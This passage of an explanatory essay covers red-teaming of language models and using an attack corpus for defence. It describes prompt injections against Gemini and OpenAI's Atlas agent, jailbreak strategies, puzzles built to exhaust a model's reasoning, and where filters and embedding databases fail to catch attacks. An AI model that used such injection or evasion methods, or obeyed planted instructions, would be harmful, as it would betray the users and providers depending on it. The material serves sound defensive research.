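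Their most important result for a stored attack corpus comes from replaying old attacks. Of 1,799 prompts with injections they had developed against Gemini 2.0, 92 percent succeeded against that model but only 18 percent succeeded against Gemini 2.5. If they had not also searched for new attacks, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was much more robust than it was. The two tests cover different tools and data, so the gap between them is approximate, but it is too large to ignore. Testing a defence only with known attacks mainly shows whether it handles those attacks.

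A fresh search doesn't always find the strongest attack, however. Shi and colleagues tried the three methods against eight defences added to Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 combinations of method and defence, searching with the defence in place did at least as well as reusing injections found on the undefended model, but reuse did better in the other eight. They suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without removing the weakness. A provider should therefore replay old attacks as well as search for new ones.

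A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is secure. Some attacks had relatively low success rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, which Google attributes to the model's weaker abilities. An attack may fail only because the model can't follow the attacker's instructions, and the next, more capable version may lose that protection.

### Does the provider have the advantage?

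Perez and colleagues listed four advantages that internal red teams have over outside attackers: they can test without rate limits, can access the model's internals and training data, know more about the system, and can act first. The later accounts support some of these advantages more than others.

Unlimited queries help the provider less than one might expect. In the table's scenarios, TAP needed between 2,160 and 4,320 queries to find its best injection, which many outsiders could afford on a cheap model. The extra capacity is more useful when the provider wants thousands of varied attacks for training, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. Rate limits probably matter more for prompts that exhaust computation, since outsiders who pay by the token pay for every long reply during their search. They can avoid this expense by searching on an open model and trying the results elsewhere,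 because attacks often transfer between models.

OpenAI's attacker model can see the agent's full reasoning, which the company does not show to users. OpenAI expects this access to keep it ahead of outsiders, but it has not published a comparison with an attacker that lacks it. In Google's tests, Actor Critic and Beam Search used the probabilities that Gemini assigns to possible replies, while TAP saw only the replies. TAP still generally needed the fewest queries and was the most successful method against Gemini 2.5. An outsider would therefore have lost little in these tests by lacking internal access, though a better method might exploit it.

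A provider's knowledge of its own system helps it design attacks that get around its defences, but can also narrow its search. Perez and colleagues point out that a judge trained to recognise hate speech will not detect misinformation, and that outside attackers may cause a kind of harm the red team never considered. A red team that looks only for content policy violations would also miss a puzzle whose content is harmless but which occupies a server for ten minutes. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red-teaming generally for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it. For example, testing the model alone would not reveal that flat-rate subscriptions and generous message quotas help make long replies profitable for an attacker.

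Perez and colleagues consider acting first perhaps the most important advantage, because the provider can repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. OpenAI reports doing this with the attacks that prompted its December update. It had also been strengthening Atlas's defences long before the launch in October 2025. Yet Fortune (2025) reported that month that users had already published working injections. In one, a button on a web page made the agent replace the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link. The early work presumably reduced the number of weaknesses that outsiders could find, but some remained.

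### The people who do the work

People still do red-teaming alongside automated search. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it at technology companies, universities and other organisations. More than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven of 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they found poorly suited to their work. OpenAI and Google built automated attackers to test their own products, and a smaller company that buys a general tool may not get comparable results.

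Red teams often received a product shortly before release, when its design was complete and there was little opportunity to change it. They rarely used research on its users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the work was meant to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. At one social media company, each member of a four-person team monitored an assigned list of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond those lists. An attack corpus from such a team would mostly contain attacks the team's managers already expected.

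Managers may also want red teams to find fewer attacks. One contractor described an exercise in which his team made a system produce false reports of a weather disaster. The managers first thought the material might be useful for publicity, but later became furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he told the researchers. A provider that rewards staff for a low attack success rate creates a similar pressure, because the easiest way to lower the rate is to search less thoroughly.

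Majumdar and colleagues note that red-teaming can also cause psychological harm and make people less productive, through exposure to harmful content and the habit of thinking like an attacker. Ren and colleagues found that the burden fell disproportionately on marginalised workers, especially where employers offered little support. One of only two women in the study described her discomfort when male colleagues presented pornographic material as part of their work on detecting it.

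The study had 17 interviewees, some of them recruited through earlier participants, so it can't establish how common these problems are. The strain probably also depends on the attack, because testing jailbreaks involves reading the material that the provider tries to block, whereas searching for puzzles that make a model think too long mostly involves reading puzzles. An automatic judge reduces the reading, but if people have to confirm its finds, they still see the worst of them.

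## The attack corpus: what is recorded and how much it covers

A confirmed attack stays useful only if someone can run it again later and compare the results. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI commonly asks outside red-teamers to record the prompt and reply, or the whole conversation, along with the kind of problem, a risk level and the reasons for that level. An attack corpus needs to record more than this if filters and caches draw on it, because those programs act on an entry without a person reading it first.

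### What one record holds

The invented record below describes a prompt meant to make the model use excessive computation. The provider counts a run as a success if the model generates more than 10,000 tokens.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt and conversation | A scheduling puzzle whose conditions cannot all hold, as the first message |
| Model version | Version A, public release of 3 June |
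| Settings | High reasoning effort, cap of 32,768 tokens, no tools |
| Results | 21,400, 18,900, 24,600, 3,100 and 20,500 tokens: four successes in five runs |
| Cost of testing | 88,500 generated tokens |
| Attack family | Puzzles with contradictory conditions |
| Origin | Automated search, 12 June, variant of an earlier record |
| Fix | Stored reply that no solution exists, after a check by a program |
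| Retest | Version B, same settings: no successes in five runs, average 900 tokens |

A colleague who has only the prompt might try it once and get a short reply. This could be the one run in five that fails. The colleague may also have capped output at 8,192 tokens, so that no run could pass 10,000, or tested version B while customers still using version A remain exposed. Without the version and settings, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

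Repeated runs matter most for attacks that work only some of the time. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ in each run, all $n$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. A prompt that works 30 percent of the time has a 34 percent chance of failing three runs in a row, but an attacker can send it again.

Records also go out of date quickly. Most of the injections Google developed against Gemini 2.0 failed against its successor. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from tests of an early version can be obsolete by the time the system is finished. If an attack fails on retest, the provider can remove the prompt from its detection database, but the record is still worth keeping for future tests because a later version may bring the weakness back.

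A prompt injection needs a longer record. The planted passage means little without the page or email around it, the user's task, the tools the agent could call, and the state of its files before the run. The record should also include evidence that the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as an entry in a transaction log.

### Uses that compete for the same prompts

The detection database needs an embedding and a label for each prompt, and a few typical prompts from a family may be enough. To train a filter, a provider needs many variants, along with ordinary requests that resemble them, or the filter may learn to reject every puzzle. To train the model itself, the provider needs a good reply to each attack prompt. The response cache needs verified answers, and it can hold them only for prompts that make sense without a user's own documents.

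To measure a defence, a provider needs prompts that it did not use to build it. A detection database will recognise any prompt it contains, so testing it with one of those prompts shows only that the lookup works. Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann (2017) made a similar point about intrusion detection at Microsoft in *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection*. They ran common attack tools to generate test data, but warned colleagues not to tune the detector to those data because it would learn to recognise the tools instead of real attacks.

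Holding attacks out for testing creates a conflict, because a known attack that is missing from the provider's defences can still work. For a filter or a database, the provider can avoid this by building a test copy without the held-out attacks, measuring how well it handles them, and then adding them to the live version. Training a large model twice is much more expensive, so the provider may have to keep some attacks out of training and block them in another way until it has new ones to test with.

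### Holding back whole families

Choosing individual test prompts at random can overstate how well a defence handles new attacks. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 prompts in 50 families of 20, and the provider picks 200 prompts at random for testing. Each test prompt then has about 15 relatives among the 800 used to build the defence, so a good score may show only that the defence recognises rewordings. If the provider instead holds back ten whole families, it still has 200 test prompts, but none has a relative among the prompts used to build the defence. The result is less certain than 200 prompts would suggest, because the provider has tested only ten different ideas.

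A provider has to divide its attack prompts between a filter and the filter's test before anyone generates variants of them. If variants of the same prompt go into both, the test is contaminated. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI generated such variants for the image generator DALL-E 3. It used red-teamers' prompts as seeds from which GPT-4 wrote many more, and turned these into an automated test.

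A large corpus can have little variety. The test set in *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on defending against jailbreaks, has 25,760 harmful prompts, made by applying 22 attacks from seven families to each of 1,120 base requests and also keeping the plain versions. Splitting these prompts by request tests how a defence handles new topics but leaves all 22 attacks on both sides of the split, while splitting them by attack tests how it handles new attacks but leaves all the requests on both sides. To test both at once, a provider has to hold back some requests and some attacks.

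*Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a published set of attacks in which the prompts in one family all make the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of characters at the end. A detector could do well on them by recognising the request and ignoring the attack. The researchers therefore rebuilt the family around 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the added strings.

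*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a random split of the data can overstate a filter's performance. Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activity of four language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, and tested them both by standard cross-validation and on a dataset excluded from training. AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack higher than a random ordinary prompt, was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher under cross-validation. Several standard corrections did not eliminate the difference.

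Part of the reason is that datasets have recognisable styles. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset, and it reached 96.6 percent accuracy. In a provider's corpus, most attack prompts may come from one attacker model and most ordinary prompts from chat logs, so a filter could learn to tell the attacker model's writing from human writing. It would then miss an attack that a person wrote. This is one reason to record each prompt's origin and to hold back some origins, as well as some attack families, from training.

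Detectors can also do very well on attack families they have never seen. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector called AdvGuard by leaving one of four attack families out of training at a time. AdvGuard caught 99.98 percent of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. But all four families try to extract a company's hidden instructions to its model, so they are fairly similar. The ordinary test prompts also came from the same pool as the ordinary training prompts, which makes the lack of false alarms less impressive. The result supports using the corpus against new variants of a narrow attack, but is weak evidence about a corpus that mixes jailbreaks, injections and exhausting puzzles.

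### How likely is the next find to be new?

However carefully the provider divides its corpus, it cannot hold back families it has never found. It can estimate how often its search would still turn up a new one. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre in the Second World War, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. If $n$ is the number of finds and $f_1$ the number of families with exactly one find, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find belongs to an unseen family is

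$$P(\text{new family}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If a corpus holds 1,000 finds and 120 families appear in it only once, the chance that the next find belongs to a new family is about 120/1,000, or 12 percent. This is because a find picked at random from the corpus has a 12 percent chance of having no family member among the other 999, and the next find is in nearly the same position relative to the existing corpus.

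If 12 percent of successful attacks belong to a new family, the provider can expect to find a new family about once every eight successful attacks. If only 1 percent of attempts succeed, that takes more than 800 attempts on average.

The estimate concerns the share of future finds, not the share of families. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, who applied these methods to the automated search for software bugs, also uses a formula from ecology for the number of species that a survey has missed:

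$$\text{unseen families} \approx \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here $f_2$ is the number of families seen exactly twice. If the corpus contains 300 families and 60 of them appear twice, the formula gives about 120 unseen families. The provider would then have found around 71 percent of the families, which account for 88 percent of the attacks its search finds. The remaining families are mostly rare, but one of them could still be dangerous.

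How precise is the 12 percent? *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for independent samples. With a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is off by no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

With 1,000 finds and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the true chance could be from zero to 28 percent. With 10,000 finds, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. The margin has to hold for every possible mixture of families, so the actual error is often much smaller.

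How the provider groups prompts into families can matter more than this margin. Counting two rewordings of one puzzle as separate families adds families with a single find and raises the estimate, as *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes for a similar measurement. If regrouping reduced the 120 single finds to 40, the estimate would fall from 12 to 4 percent with no new attacks found. A coverage figure therefore can't be interpreted without the grouping rule. A family with one find also gives a filter very little to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to include situations with too few examples as well as those with none.

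### Why the estimate doesn't carry over to another attacker

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that each find is an independent draw from the same search. Böhme notes that the claims in his own example hold only for inputs that the bug-hunting program can generate. If a red team's attacker model writes only logic puzzles, the estimate gives the chance of finding a new type of logic puzzle. The 12 percent does not measure an outsider's chance of succeeding with instructions hidden in web pages, because that is a different search.

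A search that learns from its successes breaks the assumption even without a new attacker. An attacker model that settles on a few reliable tricks will find many successful attacks but few new families, which lowers the estimate even though other weaknesses remain. Böhme's 2018 experiments suggested that the estimates held up reasonably well for a program that adapts its search. However, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for non-adaptive searches substantially understate the remaining risk in adaptive ones. An engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach an acceptable level of risk.

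A provider can reduce this problem by setting aside part of its budget for a search that follows fixed rules and does not learn from earlier finds. It can then calculate the estimate from that search alone, though the result still describes only that search.

Checking the estimate daily and stopping when it first drops below a target creates another error, because a random dip can end the search too early. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues developed an upper bound that remains valid however often the tester checks it. They tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of an unseen failure was below 10 percent. These were ordinary failures, not attacks, so the figure is only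 a rough guide to the effort a red team would need.

Their method can also correct for a known difference between testing and real use. If a type of task makes up 10 percent of the test sessions but 30 percent of real ones, the method counts each unseen failure on that task three times. A provider could use this if it had deliberately tested some tasks more than others. It could not correct for attackers' behavior in the same way, because it does not know how often they will try each idea, and no weight can make up for an idea missing from the tests. The method also ignores severity. Li and colleagues point out that a very rare failure may cause enormous harm, and that sampling cannot establish an upper limit on that harm.

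### Training the model on the corpus

Adversarial training is further training on attack prompts paired with the replies the provider wants. It makes those replies more likely by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The effect can extend to similar prompts without a database lookup, and it also works on text that an agent fetches after the input filter has run. But while a provider can quickly delete a bad database entry, reversing harmful training effects requires restoring an earlier version of the model or training it again.

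Liu and colleagues want the model to learn shorter reasoning for exhausting puzzles. The provider could run the model on each puzzle several times and train it on the shortest correct reply. If a puzzle is impossible, the correct reply says that it has no solution. Training on short replies without checking them would teach the model to give up early.

Training a model to give shorter replies to attack puzzles can also make it worse at ordinary users' mathematics, because the same parameters handle both. As an invented example, suppose that out of a million requests, 2,000 are attack puzzles and 50,000 are hard but legitimate problems. Training cuts the average reply to an attack from 18,759 tokens to 5,000, which saves 27.5 million tokens, but makes the model wrong on an extra 2 percent of the legitimate problems. That is 1,000 more wrong answers, or one for about every 27,500 tokens saved,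 fewer than the model previously used on two attack puzzles. The provider therefore has to test accuracy on problems that look like the attacks, as well as on general conversation. Similarly, training against jailbreaks may make the model refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

Google's tests of Gemini 2.5, published in 2025, give some evidence that such training carries over to attack routes it left out. Averaged over the three search methods, attack success fell between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 by about as much through the calendar, which the training had left out, as through email. But the strongest method remained almost as successful through the calendar as before. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole improvement.

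OpenAI published no comparable figures for its update to Atlas, and Liu and colleagues did not test their own proposal. The case for training models to reason briefly on attack puzzles therefore rests on an analogy with prompt injection. One weakness of this analogy is that a model can learn to ignore instructions in a stranger's email and still do the user's task, but it cannot ignore a puzzle the user has asked it to solve.

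### Security, privacy and sharing

Attackers have reason to steal a collection of working attacks, because it saves them the work of searching and reveals what the provider has not found. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. They call for strict access rules and responsible disclosure, which normally means telling the affected company before the public.

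The provider can limit the damage from a leak by storing the parts of each record separately. The filter that checks live traffic needs embeddings and labels, not the original text or the test results. Only the people who rerun attacks need the full record. Access should be most restricted for prompts that still work, and the provider can relax it once a fix has passed retests.

Jailbreak attempts recorded from real users may include a name, a medical history or part of a private document, and the sender may have been an innocent user whose request merely took a long time. Keeping only the embedding does not make the prompt anonymous, because an embedding is useful only if it preserves much of the meaning. It is safer for the red team to reproduce the trick with invented details, confirm that it still works and delete the original.

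Deletion becomes harder as a prompt spreads through the defences. If a user has the right to have a prompt erased, the provider must find its embedding, its stored answer and every variant that still contains the private details. The entry for origin makes this possible. Removing the prompt's influence from a model already trained on it is harder, which is a good reason to remove personal details before training. A provider may also be unable to pool all its users' attacks in one corpus if rules restrict where data can be moved. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe rules that prevented Microsoft from moving data out of certain regions and affected how it could build and test its detectors.

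Many attacks transfer between models, so providers can warn each other by sharing the ones they discover. Siva Kumar and colleagues saw little incentive for an attacked company to publish its raw logs, since doing so could invite scrutiny. They also thought another company's logs would be less useful for training, because systems differ. Attack prompts are easier to reuse than server logs because they are ordinary text, but the recipient still has to run them on its own models. Exchanging embeddings instead of text works only if both companies use the same embedding model.

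The corpus is more likely to leak when more companies hold it. If each of $k$ companies has an independent chance $q$ of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is $1-(1-q)^k$. For ten companies with a 2 percent chance each, that is about 18 percent. Providers can reduce the harm a leak would do by first sharing a description of the weakness and a way to test for it, and holding back the most effective prompts until the others have had time to repair their models. The delay also carries a risk, because an attacker may find the same prompts in the meantime.

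## The detection database: recognising requests by known attacks

A provider that uses its attack corpus as a filter has to decide how closely a request must resemble a known attack before the system acts on it. The strictest rule is exact matching, which flags a request only if its text is the same as a stored attack prompt. Nearest-neighbour search converts the request into an embedding and finds the stored attack prompts with the closest embeddings. The provider can also use examples of attack prompts and ordinary requests to train a classifier, a program that scores new requests and no longer needs the corpus once it is trained.

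The system can check for exact matches by comparing a short fingerprint of each request with stored fingerprints of attack prompts, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. This takes little compute, and with long prompts it rarely flags anyone by mistake. But an attacker can get past it by changing one name or number in a puzzle, so it mainly stops people who copy a published attack.

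Nearest-neighbour search can recognise reworded attacks. A provider can add a new attack within minutes, without training anything, and if a user complains, staff can find the entry that caused the match and delete it. The main weakness is that a database of attacks holds no information about ordinary requests. If it contains a timetable puzzle with contradictory conditions, a school administrator's request for help with a real timetable may be close to that entry. A classifier trained on both types of request may learn the difference, but the provider has to retrain it to cover a new attack family, and its decisions are harder to explain.

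### From a request to a match

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual steps. The provider collects attack prompts from public sources and its own red-teaming, and stores their embeddings with labels for the type of threat. It then embeds each request with the same model and flags the request if its similarity to a stored attack exceeds a threshold. The provider adjusts this threshold according to how many false alarms it can accept, and adds new attacks to the database as it finds them.

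Searching the database takes very little computation. Comparing a request with 50,000 embeddings of 1,000 numbers each takes 50 million multiplications, while a language model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion to generate a single token. Computing the request's embedding adds one pass through the embedding model, which also takes little computation if that model is small. Switching to a better embedding model is more work, because the provider has to recompute every stored embedding from the original text.

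Vigil is an open-source program that scans prompts for attacks. Its project page, *Security scanner for LLM prompts*, shows a sample result for a three-word command to disregard earlier instructions. Vigil lists distances instead of similarities, so zero means that two texts have the same embedding. The closest entry is the same command, at a distance of almost exactly zero. The next three each replace one word with a synonym, at distances from 0.03 to 0.07. Even a request that exactly matches an entry could be innocent, since a user who has changed her mind about the layout of a letter might write the same three words.

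Some systems use more than the closest entry. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper on defending against jailbreaks, bases its score on the three most similar entries. This reduces the effect of a single mislabelled entry, but it can delay protection against a new attack. Suppose a request has a similarity of 0.95 to the only stored example of a new attack family, and 0.60 and 0.55 to the next two closest entries. If the system averages the three, the score is 0.70, which is below most thresholds a provider would choose.

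False alarms increase with the size of the database. If each entry has a one in ten million chance of matching a random ordinary request, 50,000 entries will together match about 0.5 percent of ordinary requests. Near-copies of existing entries add fewer false alarms because they match the same requests, but they also add little protection. A variant is therefore worth storing only if it catches held-out attacks that the existing entries miss.

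### Blocking, reviewing and limiting effort

When the system finds a match, the provider can block the request, send it for a closer check, or let the model answer with less computation. Blocking is reasonable when the match is very close and the attack would produce dangerous material, but it is harsh when the stored prompt is a puzzle, because the user may only want the solution.

A closer check usually means running a second, more expensive model on the flagged request. People read too slowly to check requests during a conversation, but they can examine a sample afterwards and remove database entries that cause false alarms. A second model is more useful against jailbreaks than against exhausting puzzles, which a model had great difficulty telling apart from ordinary ones in the tests described below.

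For exhausting puzzles, the provider can apply a lower token cap only to requests that match. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, a puzzle that would otherwise use 18,759 tokens uses at least 14,663 fewer. Users who match by mistake still get an answer if the model can finish within the cap. But the users most likely to match by mistake are those with difficult problems, who need the tokens most. A provider could let them request a longer attempt that counts as several messages against their quota. Honest users would rarely mind, and an attacker would use up the quota faster.

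The provider can respond differently to different matches. It could block requests that closely match a serious jailbreak, limit the effort spent on those that match a puzzle, and only record weaker matches. This is a reason to store the attack family with each embedding, because the provider can't tell from similarity alone what harm a request could do.

### Systems that store past attacks

Developers were building databases of this kind by 2023. The page for *Rebuff*, an open-source project to defend against prompt injection, describes four layers: simple rules, a language model that examines the prompt, a database of embeddings of earlier attacks, and canary tokens. A canary token is a secret word that the application adds to its instructions to the model. If the word appears in the reply, the user's prompt has made the model reveal those instructions, and Rebuff can store the prompt's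 embedding to recognise similar attempts later.

Vigil combines several scanners and comes with ready-made sets of embeddings for known attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Vigil*, it can automatically add a prompt to its database when enough scanners flag it as an attack. This lets it store attacks that the database missed but other scanners detected.

Neither project shows that such a database works well in a large service. Vigil is experimental and Rebuff is a prototype, according to their project pages. Vigil's creator, Adam M. Swanda, told Help Net Security that it was more a demonstration of what is possible than something he expected companies to use directly in production. Rebuff's code repository dates from April 2023, and its code was last changed in August 2024, according to a May 2025 record from ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

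Newer research uses stored attacks in ways other than blocking similar requests. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores harmful requests together with safe replies. For each new request, the system retrieves the most similar examples and places them before the request so that the model can imitate the safe replies. An innocent user whose request retrieves these examples can still get a normal answer, so a false match does less harm than it would with blocking.

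Chen and colleagues first checked whether retrieval finds the right type of attack. They added a few examples of a new attack to a database of up to 50,000 other harmful requests and counted how often the four retrieved examples belonged to that attack. For two of the three attacks, 8 to 16 stored examples were enough to bring the rate close to 100 percent. Retrieval was less accurate for the third attack, which translated requests into another language. The researchers attribute this to multilingual prompts already in the database.

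They also found that examples work better when they are relevant to the attack. A fixed set of safe examples reduced the success rate of one new jailbreak from 53.4 to 40.6 percent, averaged over three small open models, though one model became slightly more vulnerable. Four examples made for that attack brought average success rates below 10 percent. This supports the idea that a few attacks found by a red team can protect against later ones in the same family. But every entry in the database was a harmful request. The accurate retrieval therefore shows that embeddings can be used to distinguish one jailbreak from another, but the test did not cover distinguishing jailbreaks from innocent requests.

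Other systems try to match the idea behind an attack instead of its wording. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (2025), the system writes an abstract description of the request and compares its embedding with those of known attacks. It retrieves up to five related attack prompts if any similarity exceeds a threshold, and otherwise classifies the request directly. *GuardrailAgent* adds a second store of jailbreak strategies taken from research papers and technical reports, and consults it when a request does not closely match any stored prompt. In both designs, a request that matches nothing still gets a further check, which a detection database alone does not provide.

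### Would a database catch ReasoningBomb's puzzles?

The similarity of ReasoningBomb's own prompts is a starting point for judging how well matching would work against it. During training, the attacking model wrote groups of eight prompts from the same instruction, and Liu and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity within these groups. They repeated this with different weights on the reward for variety.

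| Weight of the reward for variety | Limit of 128 tokens | Limit of 256 tokens | Limit of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Without the reward, one stored prompt would match nearly everything the attacker sends, even at a very strict threshold. With the full reward, a typical pair of prompts would not match at a threshold of 0.9. Matching therefore works better against repetitive attackers, such as people who copy a published prompt or run an automated attacker that repeats one trick.

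The shortest prompts remained the most similar. During training with the full reward, their average similarity rose from about 0.28 to 0.69, mostly between the 50th and 80th steps. Liu and colleagues suspect that a tight token limit leaves fewer puzzles that work. They also suggest that more varied training data could make the attacks more diverse, so a provider could see less similarity than these figures show.

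However, a database looks for the entry closest to a request, so matching can be nearly perfect even when the average similarity between prompts is low. Suppose an attacker uses 50 puzzle templates equally often, and two prompts have a similarity of 0.95 if they come from the same template and 0.40 if they don't. The average over random pairs is 0.95/50 + 0.40 × 49/50, or about 0.41. But if the database holds one prompt from each template, every new prompt will match an entry with a similarity of 0.95.

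The averages also don't measure how many honest users a database would flag. The example prompts in the paper include counting problems, word puzzles, timetables and mechanics exercises with pulleys and inclined planes. A student's physics homework could be closer to a stored mechanics exercise than another of the attacker's puzzles is. To find out whether matching works, researchers would have to compare how closely held-out attack prompts match their nearest stored prompts with how closely ordinary puzzles and homework do. Liu and colleagues did not test a database of known attacks.

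They did test a filter that needs no stored attacks. Part of it measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. If the model assigns probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens, given the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Random strings of tokens have far higher perplexity, so a perplexity filter catches them easily, but ReasoningBomb's puzzles are ordinary English. The other part of the filter used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether a prompt seemed intended to cause excessive reasoning. The filter flagged any prompt that failed either check.

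| Prompts sent to Qwen3-32B | Flagged at input | Flagged from the first 2,000 tokens of output | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problems | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Engorgio | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| OverThink | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| ReasoningBomb, limit of 512 tokens | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The input filter caught all of Engorgio's nonsense strings but only 0.2 percent of ReasoningBomb's prompts. The output check flagged 1.3 percent of the attacks and 1.1 percent of the AIME problems, which are legitimate, so it could barely separate them. With 30 problems and three runs each, 1.1 percent is one reply out of 90.

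The absence of false alarms at input is also weak evidence. A filter that wrongly flagged 9.5 percent of competition problems would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 30. The test also covered only the longest type of ReasoningBomb prompt, and a judge could miss these puzzles because nothing in them is suspicious. A database can still be used to recognise them, because the provider already knows from its own tests that the stored version takes a lot of compute. This is the best reason to expect a database to do better than the filters in this experiment.

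### Rapid Response: learning from one example

The main controlled comparison of ways to turn a few known attacks into a filter is *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which covers jailbreaks rather than exhausting puzzles. It measured how well a provider could block a type of jailbreak after seeing only a few successful examples. The six jailbreak strategies tested included disguising a harmful request as a document to complete, writing it in code and approaching it gradually over several messages. The protected models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with Meta's Llama Guard 2 checking the input. All of these models are now old, so the results are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often attacks succeed today.

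For each strategy, Peng and colleagues used a language model to summarise how an observed jailbreak worked and write 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful requests. They gave the observed jailbreaks, the variants and ordinary requests to five defences.

| Defence | How it uses the attacks | Results on altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A model writes text patterns that match them | Much weaker than on the original strategies |
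| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns from their embeddings | Much weaker than on the original strategies |
| Fine-tuned filter | Llama Guard 2 receives further training on them | Somewhat weaker, but the best of the five |
| Filter with retrieved examples | Llama Guard 2 sees the five most similar attacks before deciding | Less of a drop than for patterns or embeddings |
| Defence prompt | The system adds a text to the request to counter the attack | Sometimes better than on the original strategies |

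Given one observed example of each strategy, the fine-tuned filter cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6 percent on average, and cut that of altered versions by 93.6 percent. For an attack that originally succeeded half the time, these reductions would leave success rates of 0.2 and 3.2 percent.

The regular expressions were nearly as effective after one example, reducing the success rate of the original attack strategies more than fifteenfold. But they lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed, because a pattern written for one wording often doesn't match another. The altered attacks used a different code, for example, or placed the harmful request in a different type of document.

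None of the five defences is a plain detection database, which would flag any request similar enough to a known attack. The filter with retrieved examples is the closest, because it looks up similar attacks by cosine similarity, but Llama Guard makes the decision. The embedding classifier learns a boundary between attacks and ordinary requests without looking up similar attacks. Its poor results on altered attacks are a reason to doubt that embeddings can catch them reliably, though Peng and colleagues used a small embedding model and a larger one might do better. The comparison suggests that a database would be more useful for finding relevant examples than for deciding on its own whether a request is an attack.

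When trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, the fine-tuned filter left an average attack success rate of 12 percent across original and altered attacks. Training it on the full set of generated variants reduced the rate to about 1.3 percent. The regular expressions and the embedding classifier also improved with the variants, but only by about half. These results support using prompts found in red-teaming to generate more prompts before building a filter. But some variants failed. In one, the model was supposed to request a guide to breaking into a network, but the decoded text was a question about how to make access secure. Training a filter on many such failures would make it block innocent requests.

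All five defences refused more ordinary requests than the original system did, although the fine-tuned filter refused only slightly more. The test was fairly easy because its ordinary requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that also supplied the ordinary requests used to train the defences. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the filter's good performance probably came from learning WildChat's style. Fomin's work on recognisable datasets, described earlier, gives reason to expect more false alarms on requests from other sources.

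Rapid response works best when a single successful attack does little damage, because the provider then has time to react. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate when one harmful answer could cause great harm. Rapid response suits exhausting puzzles because a single reply of 20,000 tokens costs the provider little, and the damage builds up only if the attacker keeps going. A provider could start the database with prompts from its own red team and add new families of attacks as they appear in live traffic.

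### Anthropic's trained filters

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, learn from artificial examples rather than depending on a list of observed attacks. The examples are generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content the model may and may not provide. This lets a filter recognise a forbidden subject even when the attack is new.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the next version, in which classifiers examine each response together with the conversation that led to it. The older classifiers examined outputs in isolation and could miss harm that was apparent only in context. Classifiers that use little compute now screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. The system also uses linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity and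 so reuse computation the model has already done.

Using two stages greatly reduces the average compute per request. Suppose the first check uses 1 unit of compute, the second uses 100, and the first passes on 2 percent of traffic. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per request, compared with 100 for running the second check every time. The drawback is that an attack missed by the first stage never reaches the second. If each stage catches 95 percent of the attacks that reach it, the two together catch about 90 percent.

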